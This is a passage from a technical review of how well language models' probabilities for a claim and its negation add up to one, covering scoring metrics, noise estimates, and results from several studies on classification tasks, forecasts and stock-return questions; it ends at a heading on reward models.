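The scores differ because the logarithm compares probabilities by their ratio. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, its answers put the chance that the claim is false at 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. If it gives 0.89 and 0.01, they put that chance at 0.11 and 0.01, a ratio of 11, so insurance against the claim being false would cost eleven times as much under the first answer as under the second.

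Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score when a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The score grows roughly with the square of the gap, so 0.5 and 0.51 score only about 0.0001, while a few large gaps can dominate an average. The score is infinite if a model gives 1 to both statements or 0 to both. It's therefore best to report the share of failed checks alongside the average score.

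### Estimating the noise floor

Even a coherent model will show gaps if its answers vary between identical requests. To estimate how large these gaps would be, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and calculated a noise floor:

$$\text{noise floor} = \text{average of } \frac{\lvert (p_1 - p_2) + (n_1 - n_2) \rvert}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a model answers 0.70 for a claim and 0.60 for its negation in the first round, then 0.74 and 0.59 in the second. Subtracting the second round from the first gives −0.04 and +0.01, which add up to −0.03. Dividing the size of that sum by $\sqrt{2}$ gives this pair's contribution, about 0.021. The subtraction removes whatever stays the same between rounds, including any real inconsistency, and leaves the noise. The formula divides by $\sqrt{2}$ because the difference contains noise from two rounds, while an ordinary gap contains noise from one. The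 correction is exact if the noise follows a bell curve and approximate otherwise.

Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average absolute gap of 0.064. When a model consistently errs in one direction, noise adds little to the average gap because it increases some gaps and reduces others. Averaging Jev's two answers before computing the gap lowered the average only to 0.063. Subtracting the noise floor from the average gap, which would leave 0.051, would therefore understate the real gap.

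Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Li and colleagues repeated 20 items on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and measured a noise floor of 0.006 in its first-token probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar ran GPT-OSS-120B five times per question at temperature 1 and still got the same number every time for 95% of questions. Averaging the five answers reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly.

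Paleka and colleagues also have a measure that allows for noise without repeats. It divides the absolute gap by $\sqrt{p(1-p) + n(1-n) + 0.001}$ and counts a failure when the result exceeds 0.129. This threshold is based on the sampling error of a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. The pair 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.45 and fails. The choice of 400 simulations determines how strict the test is, and a real model may be much noisier or steadier than this forecaster. Neither this measure nor repeating the question accounts for sensitivity to wording, which still requires the paraphrase control.

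### Comparing cautious and confident models

A model that answers close to 0 or 1 can look more coherent than a cautious one only because probabilities are compressed at the ends of the scale. The pairs (0.7, 0.6) and (0.98, 0.067) both have a log-odds gap of about 1.25, but their absolute gaps are 0.3 and 0.047.

To deal with this, Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen3.8-27B only on the 253 of 480 pairs where the models' probabilities for the original statement were within 0.10 of each other. They preferred this to comparing log-odds gaps because the difference between the models on that scale shrank from 1.74 to 1.24 when they limited probabilities to the range 0.05 to 0.95 instead of 0.01 to 0.99. Matching may select mostly easy items, so the full results should be reported alongside the matched ones.

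The margin of error also has to account for the fact that three pairs about the same item aren't independent evidence. Li and colleagues averaged within each item first, then estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole items at random, using the same items for both models in each draw.

### Models with no gap and no information

A model can eliminate its gap by giving answers that don't depend on the question. Suppose three models are tested on complement pairs, so that half of the statements are true. The first always answers 0.5. The second gives 0.01 to every true statement and 0.99 to every false one. The third gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.2 to every false one.

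| Model | Average absolute gap | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Confidently wrong | 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Right but incoherent | 0.1 | 100% | 0.025 | 1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

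Always answering 0.5 also gives a guaranteed profit of zero, a logarithmic-market score of zero and, by the formula above, a same-side rate of zero. Yet a filter that accepts only statements the model rates above 0.5 would reject both the claim and its negation in every pair. Training that rewards a small gap and nothing else can push a model toward always answering 0.5.

Real models can come close to this. GPT-5-nano gave essentially the same confidence to every test item on all three of Sun and colleagues' benchmarks. If such a model switches from "yes" to "no" whenever the question is negated, its gap is zero on every pair, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

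Matta and colleagues found a similar problem with written confidence, which for one Qwen model was nearly always close to 1. The model did well on a test of whether the confidence in a two-step answer equals the product of the confidences in its steps, since 1 times 1 is 1. But its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was only 0.56. It was also nearly certain of several competing answers to the same question, and the sum of its confidences differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

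An experimenter without an answer key can detect a model that always answers 0.5 by checking whether its probabilities vary across items. A confidently wrong model would pass this check, so detecting it requires a sample of items with known answers.

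## Results on factual statements and classifications

In September 2026, Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 items, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other 60, whether passages from a biomedical paper support a "yes", support a "no" or leave the matter open. Each item had one complement pair per label, for a total of 480 pairs. Jev returned its own probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers used first-token probabilities and numbers the model wrote, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

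| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average signed gap | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both statements accepted | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both statements rejected | 1 | 196 | 10 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 using Qwen's first-token probabilities would reject both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs. If it used Qwen's written numbers instead, its usual mistake would be to accept both. Jev's gaps were mostly small, but more of them exceeded 0.1 than with Qwen's written numbers, where gaps were rare but large.

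On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the original statement, Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so Jev's advantage over the first-token readout doesn't come from answering closer to 0 or 1. Jev's answers were also informative, since its top-rated label matched the reference label on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen. But the comparison covers only one product and one model with its reasoning disabled, and Li and colleagues caution that larger models or reasoning modes may do better.

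### The disjunction control

To test whether the word "not" caused Qwen's 196 double rejections, Li and colleagues also asked about "either Y or Z", which means the same as "not X". Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a coherent model's probabilities must average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for their opposites, whatever the right labels are. Comparing the actual averages with these values shows which kind of question causes the gap.

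| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Qwen's first-token probabilities fell further short for "either Y or Z" than for "not X", so the word "not" can't be the main problem. The readout gives too little probability to any statement that covers every label except one. The shortfall was most extreme for "entailment". On average, "the label is entailment" got a probability of 0.11, so its negation should have got 0.89 but got 0.42.

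Double negatives don't explain the gap either, since "contradiction" and "negative" had the smallest first-token gaps, 0.105 and 0.114. Leaving them out raised Qwen's average from 0.293 to 0.385.

Jev has the same signed gap as Qwen's written numbers (+0.054), but for a different reason. Jev gives too much probability to single labels and is nearly right about their negations, while Qwen's written numbers are nearly right for single labels and too high for negations. The signed gap alone does not distinguish these two biases.

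### How the gap varies with confidence

Jev's gaps were largest where its answers were least certain. When its probability for the original statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, the average absolute gap was 0.142. When the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, the average was 0.018. Some of that drop occurs because the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller difference in probability near 0 and 1, but the log-odds gap also fell, from 0.64 to 0.24. Of the 31 pairs in which Jev accepted both statements, 22 were in the 0.3 to 0.7 group.

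Qwen's first-token gap hardly changed with certainty, at 0.296 for the least certain answers, 0.333 for the middle group and 0.272 for the most certain. In many of the most certain pairs, the probability of a label was near 0, but the probability of "not" that label was well below 1. An engineer using Jev can catch most of the contradictions by sending borderline cases to a person, but with Qwen's first-token probabilities, a very low score for a claim doesn't guarantee a high score for its negation.

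Each of the 100 sentence items also had labels from 100 people. Qwen's gap tended to be larger on items where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.45. For Jev the correlation was 0.08, too weak to distinguish from chance.

### A paraphrase control and real claims

Li and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control, but they cite an outside audit suggesting that some of these gaps may come from sensitivity to wording. On a topic-classification task, Jev's average gap between a claim and its negation was 0.016, no larger than the gap produced by a paraphrase.

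Imel and Jin (2026) include the missing control in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, though in an unusual setting. They study simulations in which language-model agents repeatedly revise their opinions after seeing each other's. Each prompt contains a claim, the agent's current probability for it and the probabilities that other agents gave. They make the opposite prompt by replacing the claim with its opposite and every probability $p$ with $1-p$. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to one.

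Their controlled test used 24 invented situations, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. In all three small models tested (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B), the gap was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase. Since "the token is red" and "the token is blue" contain no negation, this result agrees with the disjunction control. When the researchers replaced the second statement with an explicit negation of the first, the gap grew for Qwen and Llama but shrank for Gemma.

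The averages combine perfect answers with very bad ones. When the prompt included a record of what had happened, 215 of Qwen3-4B's 288 pairs summed to exactly one. Its average gap was still 0.17, so the other 73 pairs were off from one by about 0.67 on average.

Imel and Jin also tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, half of them supported and half refuted. The average absolute gap was 0.326 and the average signed gap was +0.187. Nearly all of the positive signed gap came from the supported claims, which averaged +0.349, compared with +0.025 for the refuted ones. The refuted claims still had an absolute gap of 0.287, so their signed gap was small because positive and negative errors mostly cancelled.

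These numbers aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' results. The model had to process several probabilities as well as the claim, and it may have handled those probabilities inconsistently. Some of the handwritten negations of real claims also changed the tense or made the claim more or less tentative. The controlled test avoids these changes, and its comparison with paraphrases is the better evidence that small models fail complementarity for reasons beyond general sensitivity to wording.

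### Claims of uncertain truth

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a test from claims whose truth a model couldn't look up, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They asked GPT-4o for claims with a specified chance of being true, between 10% and 90%, then removed near-duplicates and claims that couldn't sensibly have a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o also wrote the negations, and the researchers checked them by hand.

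The researchers used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 to test six models. A seventh, GPT-4o, answered only 100 because of the cost. In the simplest readout, the model wrote a percentage, and the researchers averaged five samples. For the second, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim and rated their strength, and a formula combined the ratings. The table gives the share of pairs with an absolute gap above 0.10.

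| Model | Written percentage | Step by step | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 93.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 62.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% | 61.0% |

Every model missed by more than 0.10 on over half of the pairs with every readout. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on average. Freedman and Toni also computed a weighted average of the five most probable number tokens for the two OpenAI models, with similar results (54.9% for GPT-4o mini and 58.0% for GPT-4o). GPT-4o mini's apparent lead means little because GPT-4o's figures, based on only 100 claims, have a standard error of about five percentage points.

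Gemma 7B's relatively good scores deserve some suspicion. Freedman and Toni also tested whether models gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability, as they should. With written percentages, Gemma did so only 45% of the time, versus 66% for GPT-4o. Models were prompted to give moderate probabilities when unsure, and giving similar moderate numbers to everything keeps the gaps small.

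Qwen3.8-27B's written numbers missed by more than 0.1 on only 12% of pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment, far less often than any of these older models. This difference may not reflect progress between 2024 and 2026, because Li's items came with evidence that often settled the answer, whereas Freedman and Toni deliberately chose claims that deserve intermediate probabilities. Jev's results show that such claims can produce much larger gaps within a single model.

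### Support theory and the human comparison

People's probability judgments are incoherent too. Support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) predicts that the probabilities people give a claim and its complement sum to about one, but that those they give three or more exhaustive options sum to more than one. It also predicts that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the separate possibilities. If exactly one of X, Y and Z must be true, "either Y or Z" should therefore seem more likely than "not X".

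Jev shows the human pattern for sums. Its probabilities for a label and its negation summed to fairly close to 1, while those for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on all but one item. Both results reflect Jev's bias of giving each single label about 0.047 too much probability, which counts once in a complement pair but three times in the sum of the three labels. Qwen showed the opposite of the human pattern, with first-token probabilities for the three labels summing to only 0.71. Both models gave the listed possibilities, "either Y or Z", less probability than "not X", Jev by 0.050 and Qwen by 0.063.

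*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the percentages that 19 models and a human sample attach to expressions such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' percentages for such opposites came closer to summing to 100 than the human percentages did. However, a model can interpret both words symmetrically and still contradict itself about a particular claim.

The earlier evidence of human-like incoherence in language models comes from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. One pair asked about rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, for both, for either, and for one without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into expressions that any coherent set of probabilities makes equal to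 zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not-}A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The models' results resembled those of people. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero, while those with more added terms deviated further from zero. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. In it, a person has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, estimates it from a few mental samples and combines the estimate with a prior centered on one half. The average answer is then

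$$w\theta + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of samples. Every answer moves toward one half. For a claim and its negation, the two underlying probabilities sum to one, so the average answers sum to $w + (1-w) = 1$. For three exclusive labels they sum to

$$w + \frac{3(1-w)}{2} = 1 + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

With $w = 0.8$, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 1.10, although each still sums to one with the probability of its negation. Checking complement pairs therefore can't reveal a bias toward one half, and a model with this bias can look coherent until it is tested on three options. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask the four models for the probability of an event's plain negation, so their results don't show how well the models would have done on complement pairs.

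The formula fits part of Jev's behavior. Setting $w$ to 0.72 reproduces its average of 0.380 for single labels and predicts 0.620 for "either Y or Z", close to the actual 0.624. But it also predicts 0.620 for "not X", where Jev averaged 0.674. The formula does not fit Qwen's first-token probabilities, because a pull toward one half would raise the single-label average above 1/3, and the actual average was 0.238.

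### GPT-5's near-perfect complementarity

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) report a much better result in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They repeated an experiment in which Americans had estimated Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning various states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times. Each time, the prompt included the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant, with an instruction to answer as if the outcome were still unknown.

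The complement of "Trump wins Ohio" was "Biden wins Ohio". GPT-5's average absolute gap on such pairs was 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so at most about seven of its 1,659 pairs did not sum to 100%.

The human figure can be consistent with support theory, which predicts that sums average about one. The figure is an absolute gap, so it counts errors in both directions, which would cancel in an average. Imannezhad and colleagues also note that people's sums are usually close to one when a question states the negation explicitly, which these questions didn't.

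The researchers also added up the probabilities of the four possible combinations of outcomes for two states, which should total 1. People's totals were off by 1.25 on average. Most must have been too high, since a total can't be more than 1 too low. This agrees with support theory's prediction for larger sets. GPT-5's totals were off by only 0.001, so it does not show the human pattern.

Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. Each new question came with the last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. After answering 65 for Trump in Ohio, GPT-5 could simply answer 35 for Biden. Li and colleagues sent Qwen each question separately, so it couldn't do this. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that memory should have only a minor effect, but they can't confirm this from their data because they didn't vary the number of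 visible answers.

The items were also easier, because a two-party race is a familiar contest in which the two chances should add up to 100, and no question contained "not". Easier items alone aren't enough for a small model, since Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B failed on red and blue tokens. GPT-5 is far stronger and reasoned before answering.

Knowledge of the 2020 result doesn't explain the score. In a control with 100 of the participant profiles, the researchers asked about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028, and complementarity was no worse. GPT-5 also didn't give the same number to everything, as it put Trump 82 points ahead in Missouri and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan.

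The result is therefore consistent with the gaps in other models, but it doesn't establish that stronger models have solved the problem. A fairer test would be to ask GPT-5 the questions from Li and colleagues in separate conversations. Even in the election experiment, GPT-5 broke another rule, that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen alone. It did so in 18.8% of its answers about two events both happening, compared with 58.5% for people.

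Newer models show the same unevenness. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made that error on the English questions, but they failed 29% to 33% of the time on a test of whether a probability moves in the right direction as a quantity in the question increases.

### Does better calibration bring better coherence?

Matta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although they tested two-step questions rather than claims and their negations. One of their rules is that a model should be no more confident of answering a whole question than of answering its second step once it knows the answer to the first. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the confidence the model stated in writing with the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The sampled shares were much better calibrated, with an error of 0.251 against 0.778, but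 they broke the rule on 31% of questions, compared with 4.9% for written confidence. Written confidence broke the rule less often only because nearly all the values were close to 1.

Changes to a model or prompt gave mixed results. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also reduced the gap between the model's confidence in a two-step answer and the product of its confidences in the steps, from 0.244 to 0.144. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 compared with 0.365), but this gap was 15% larger.

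At least for the product rule, the step-by-step result contradicts the abstract's conclusion that interventions which improve calibration leave coherence violations unchanged. The results suggest that calibration and coherence sometimes improve together, but that neither guarantees the other. Among the five models with results on all three measures, Llama-3-8B had the lowest calibration error and the smallest product gap, yet it broke the two-step rule most often, on 40% of questions. Small differences between models are unreliable because these comparisons used at most 200 questions per task, and calibration and coherence were measured on different question sets.

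Exactly half of the statements in a set of complement pairs are true, so a model that is calibrated on the whole set must give an average probability of 0.5, and its average signed gap must be zero. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged only 0.368 over Li and colleagues' pairs, an error that any calibration check on both wordings would reveal. Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual pairs. Lowering all of Qwen's written probabilities by 0.027 would remove their average lean toward "yes", but a filter would still accept both statements in a pair if the model had rated each of them 0.95.

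## Results on forecasts

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to language models' forecasts. In one pair of questions, the first was whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the second was whether half or fewer will be. They gave 175 pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, leaving out questions that would resolve before 2025 in case the models had seen the outcomes in training. Each model reasoned before answering, and the researchers used the median of three answers. They also gave the models four wordings of each of 104 other questions.

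| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap between a question and its negation | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Average difference between the highest and lowest of four paraphrases | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Sets of paraphrases with a difference above 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The researchers read GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and traced many of its largest gaps to simple mistakes. The model sometimes overlooked the word "not", and sometimes reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event. Either mistake leads it to give nearly the same probability for an event and its negation. A forecast of 0.9 then produces a gap of about 0.8, but a forecast of 0.5 produces little or no gap, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

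GPT-4 read the negations correctly, and its gap was no larger than the differences between its answers to paraphrases. This comparison is rough, because four answers tend to spread more widely than two, but it gives little reason to think that GPT-4 had a problem specific to negation. Both models also tended to answer in multiples of 0.05, which could explain a gap of up to 0.05.

### Questions from forecasting sites and the news

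Paleka and colleagues built a larger test in 2024. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold Markets, and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

The most detailed results are for o1-mini, which was then one of the best models at step-by-step reasoning. It failed the negation check on 58% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 52% from the news. Its average logarithmic-market scores were 0.07 and 0.08, far above the failure threshold of 0.01. A model that gave a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.75 would score about 0.07.

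But o1-mini failed the paraphrase check almost as often, on 56% and 53% of pairs. Most of its failures on negations could therefore have come from sensitivity to wording or from random variation. Newer models have since superseded all eight, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current forecasters.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues chose questions with known outcomes so they could also measure accuracy. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

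The researchers then calculated the correlation between the forecasters' Brier scores and their average scores on each consistency check. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
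| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the news questions, the forecasters that were most consistent on negations were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The measure that allows for noise showed a similar split, with correlations of 0.67 and −0.13.

Conditional checks may work better because they are harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes every negation check but fails the conditional check, which would require it to give 0.25 to "A and B". A cautious forecaster that stays near 0.5 can likewise have small gaps on negations and still forecast poorly.

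Even the high correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news. The negation check's 0.60 is hardly higher than MMLU's 0.55, but the conditional check's 0.92 and 0.71 are clearly higher than the MMLU correlations.

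If accuracy and consistency had a common cause, training a model to forecast should improve both. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced the average inconsistency of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by 15% across Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, and by 75% on the check for "and". On negations, however, the average inconsistency score rose from 0.043 to 0.063. Andrews cites the overall improvement as evidence that training on outcomes can reduce inconsistency without targeting it. The overall figure supports that claim, but the result for complement pairs does not, at least in this model.

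### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested much newer models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each prompt listed a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The researchers divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. Taking the ranges one, two or three at a time gives 14 events, and the models were asked about each one separately. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

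The 14 events include seven complement pairs and also unions, such as two adjacent ranges combined. The guaranteed profit covers all these relationships, so a high profit doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles complements poorly.

A model's average absolute gap on complement pairs can't exceed twice its average profit, because the profit on all 14 events is at least the profit on any one complement pair, which is half that pair's absolute gap.

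| | Lowest of the 15 models | Highest of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guaranteed profit | 0.002 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.199 (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Resulting limit on the average complement gap | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 |

The profits differ by a factor of almost 100, while the Brier scores are nearly the same. One reason is that next-day returns are hard to predict, so a good forecaster can score only slightly better than others. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew only the curve would score about 0.205. Another reason is that the Brier score squares errors, which makes small ones count for little. Moving one of the 14 probabilities 0.2 away from its correct value adds 0.04 to the expected error on that event, but only about 0.003 to the average over all 14.

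More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the differences in accuracy were small. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in profit, but only 32 showed one in Brier score. These results are better evidence of a link between coherence and accuracy than the negation results from 2024, but they cover only one kind of question. Some models' training data may also have extended into the test period, August to December 2025, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

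GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts had low incoherence for next-day returns but were less coherent for distant ones. When the researchers asked about a single day's return ten years later, the average profit was 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure. Questions linking two stocks or two days also raised the profit, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

### Irrelevant notes and extra information

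Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, trying seven notes in turn. They ran this experiment only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent.

Most of the notes made the model's forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the profit about tenfold. The two most harmful notes were a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". The profit also rose significantly, though by less, after notes about a phone battery at 70%, a cup of coffee that morning, fear of what the stock might do, and savings invested in the company.

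The gut feeling probably makes forecasts less consistent because the same note accompanies every question. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 0.2 for an event and 0.8 for its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The answers become 0.25 and 0.79, which sum to 1.04. The optimistic note could have a similar effect if the model takes "this" to mean whichever event the question describes. Good reasons for optimism about a stock can't make both a rise and the absence of a rise more likely.

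Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company increased it a little, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. Telling the model to count how often past returns fell in each range, and then adjust the result using its judgment, also increased it a lot. Supplying the finished counts reduced it. This may be because the instruction left more steps where separate answers could diverge, while the counts gave every answer the same starting point.

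### A current system with web search

The models in the stock experiment saw only what was in the prompt. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search, which let it look for its own evidence. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions about future events. Their test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets such as stock prices and economic statistics, all released between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negations, and the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and found no faulty ones.

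The average squared gap was 0.077 for market questions and 0.016 for dataset questions, and the square roots give typical gaps of about 0.28 and 0.13. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in an ordinary average, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.10 in 2023. Still, they show that a recent model with access to the news can give badly inconsistent forecasts.

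Much of the contradiction was random, however. Yuan and colleagues ran the system ten times on every question and averaged the answers, which reduced the overall squared gap from 0.0468 to 0.0112. If the runs were independent, averaging ten of them should leave a tenth of the random part and all of the persistent part:

$$\text{persistent} + \text{random} = 0.0468$$
$$\text{persistent} + \frac{\text{random}}{10} = 0.0112$$

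Solving these gives about 0.0396 for the random part and 0.0072 for the persistent part. Roughly 85% of the squared gap was noise, and averaging many runs would still leave a typical gap of about 0.085. A forecast from a single run includes the noise as well. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the stock questions, by contrast, hardly varied between runs. The search step may explain some of the difference, since two runs can find different articles and reach different conclusions.

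The system was also less accurate on the negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both. If it gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the event happens, its squared error is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ on the original question and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$ on the negation. The difference therefore points to an asymmetry between the wordings as well as a disagreement between the answers. It doesn't establish the cause, which may be that the model misreads some negations, that its answers to them vary more between runs, or that the negated questions, which another model wrote, are less clear than the originals.

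*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists contradictions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each question asked in a separate chat. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would. It also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% when the question was worded as whether the toll would "reach four figures". The paraphrase changed the answer by 7 points, while the negation pair summed to 5 points more than 100%. Without repeated runs, either discrepancy could be ordinary variation between runs.

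### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

A forecaster could fail on complement pairs because it favors "yes" however the question is worded. The best-known sign of this in forecasting comes from Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They gave 12 language models 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The average forecast was 57%, but only 14 questions (45%) resolved "yes". The researchers suggested that the models had something like acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

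The evidence is weaker than the 1,007 forecasts make it look, because each model answered every question several times and there were only 31 outcomes. If 57% were the right average, 17 or 18 questions should have resolved as "yes", and a shortfall of three or four could easily occur by chance.

The experiment also lacked reversed questions, so it could not separate a bias toward "yes" from a tendency to overestimate how likely events are. If a model gives 0.57 to an event with a true chance of 0.45 only because it overestimates how likely events are, it should give the negation 0.43. A bias toward "yes" would push the negation above 0.43, making the two probabilities sum to more than 1.

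Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the right test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They asked six models whether particular scientific advances would appear by a given date, using both real findings and versions altered to be false. The models were right only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, and had persistent biases toward one answer. GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B leaned strongly toward "no", while GPT-5.4 leaned mildly toward "yes", so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the biases.

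The altered questions aren't always exact opposites of the originals. In one real finding, a new type of drug strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening side effects. In the altered version, the drug did not strengthen or prolong the pain relief. If nobody tested such a drug before the deadline, the answer to both questions would be "no". A model that rejects both may therefore be coherent, and may just be reasoning, sensibly, that any very specific result is unlikely to appear by the deadline. GPT-5.4 gave roughly this reason for rejecting the real finding, but accepted the altered one.

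Researchers who tested proper complement pairs have mostly not reported the direction of the bias. Fluri and colleagues averaged absolute gaps, Yuan and colleagues averaged squared gaps, and the logarithmic-market score is the same whether a pair sums to too much or too little. Paleka and colleagues published their forecasts and questions, so anyone could find the direction for each of their models by calculating the average signed gap, without collecting new forecasts.

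## Results on reward models

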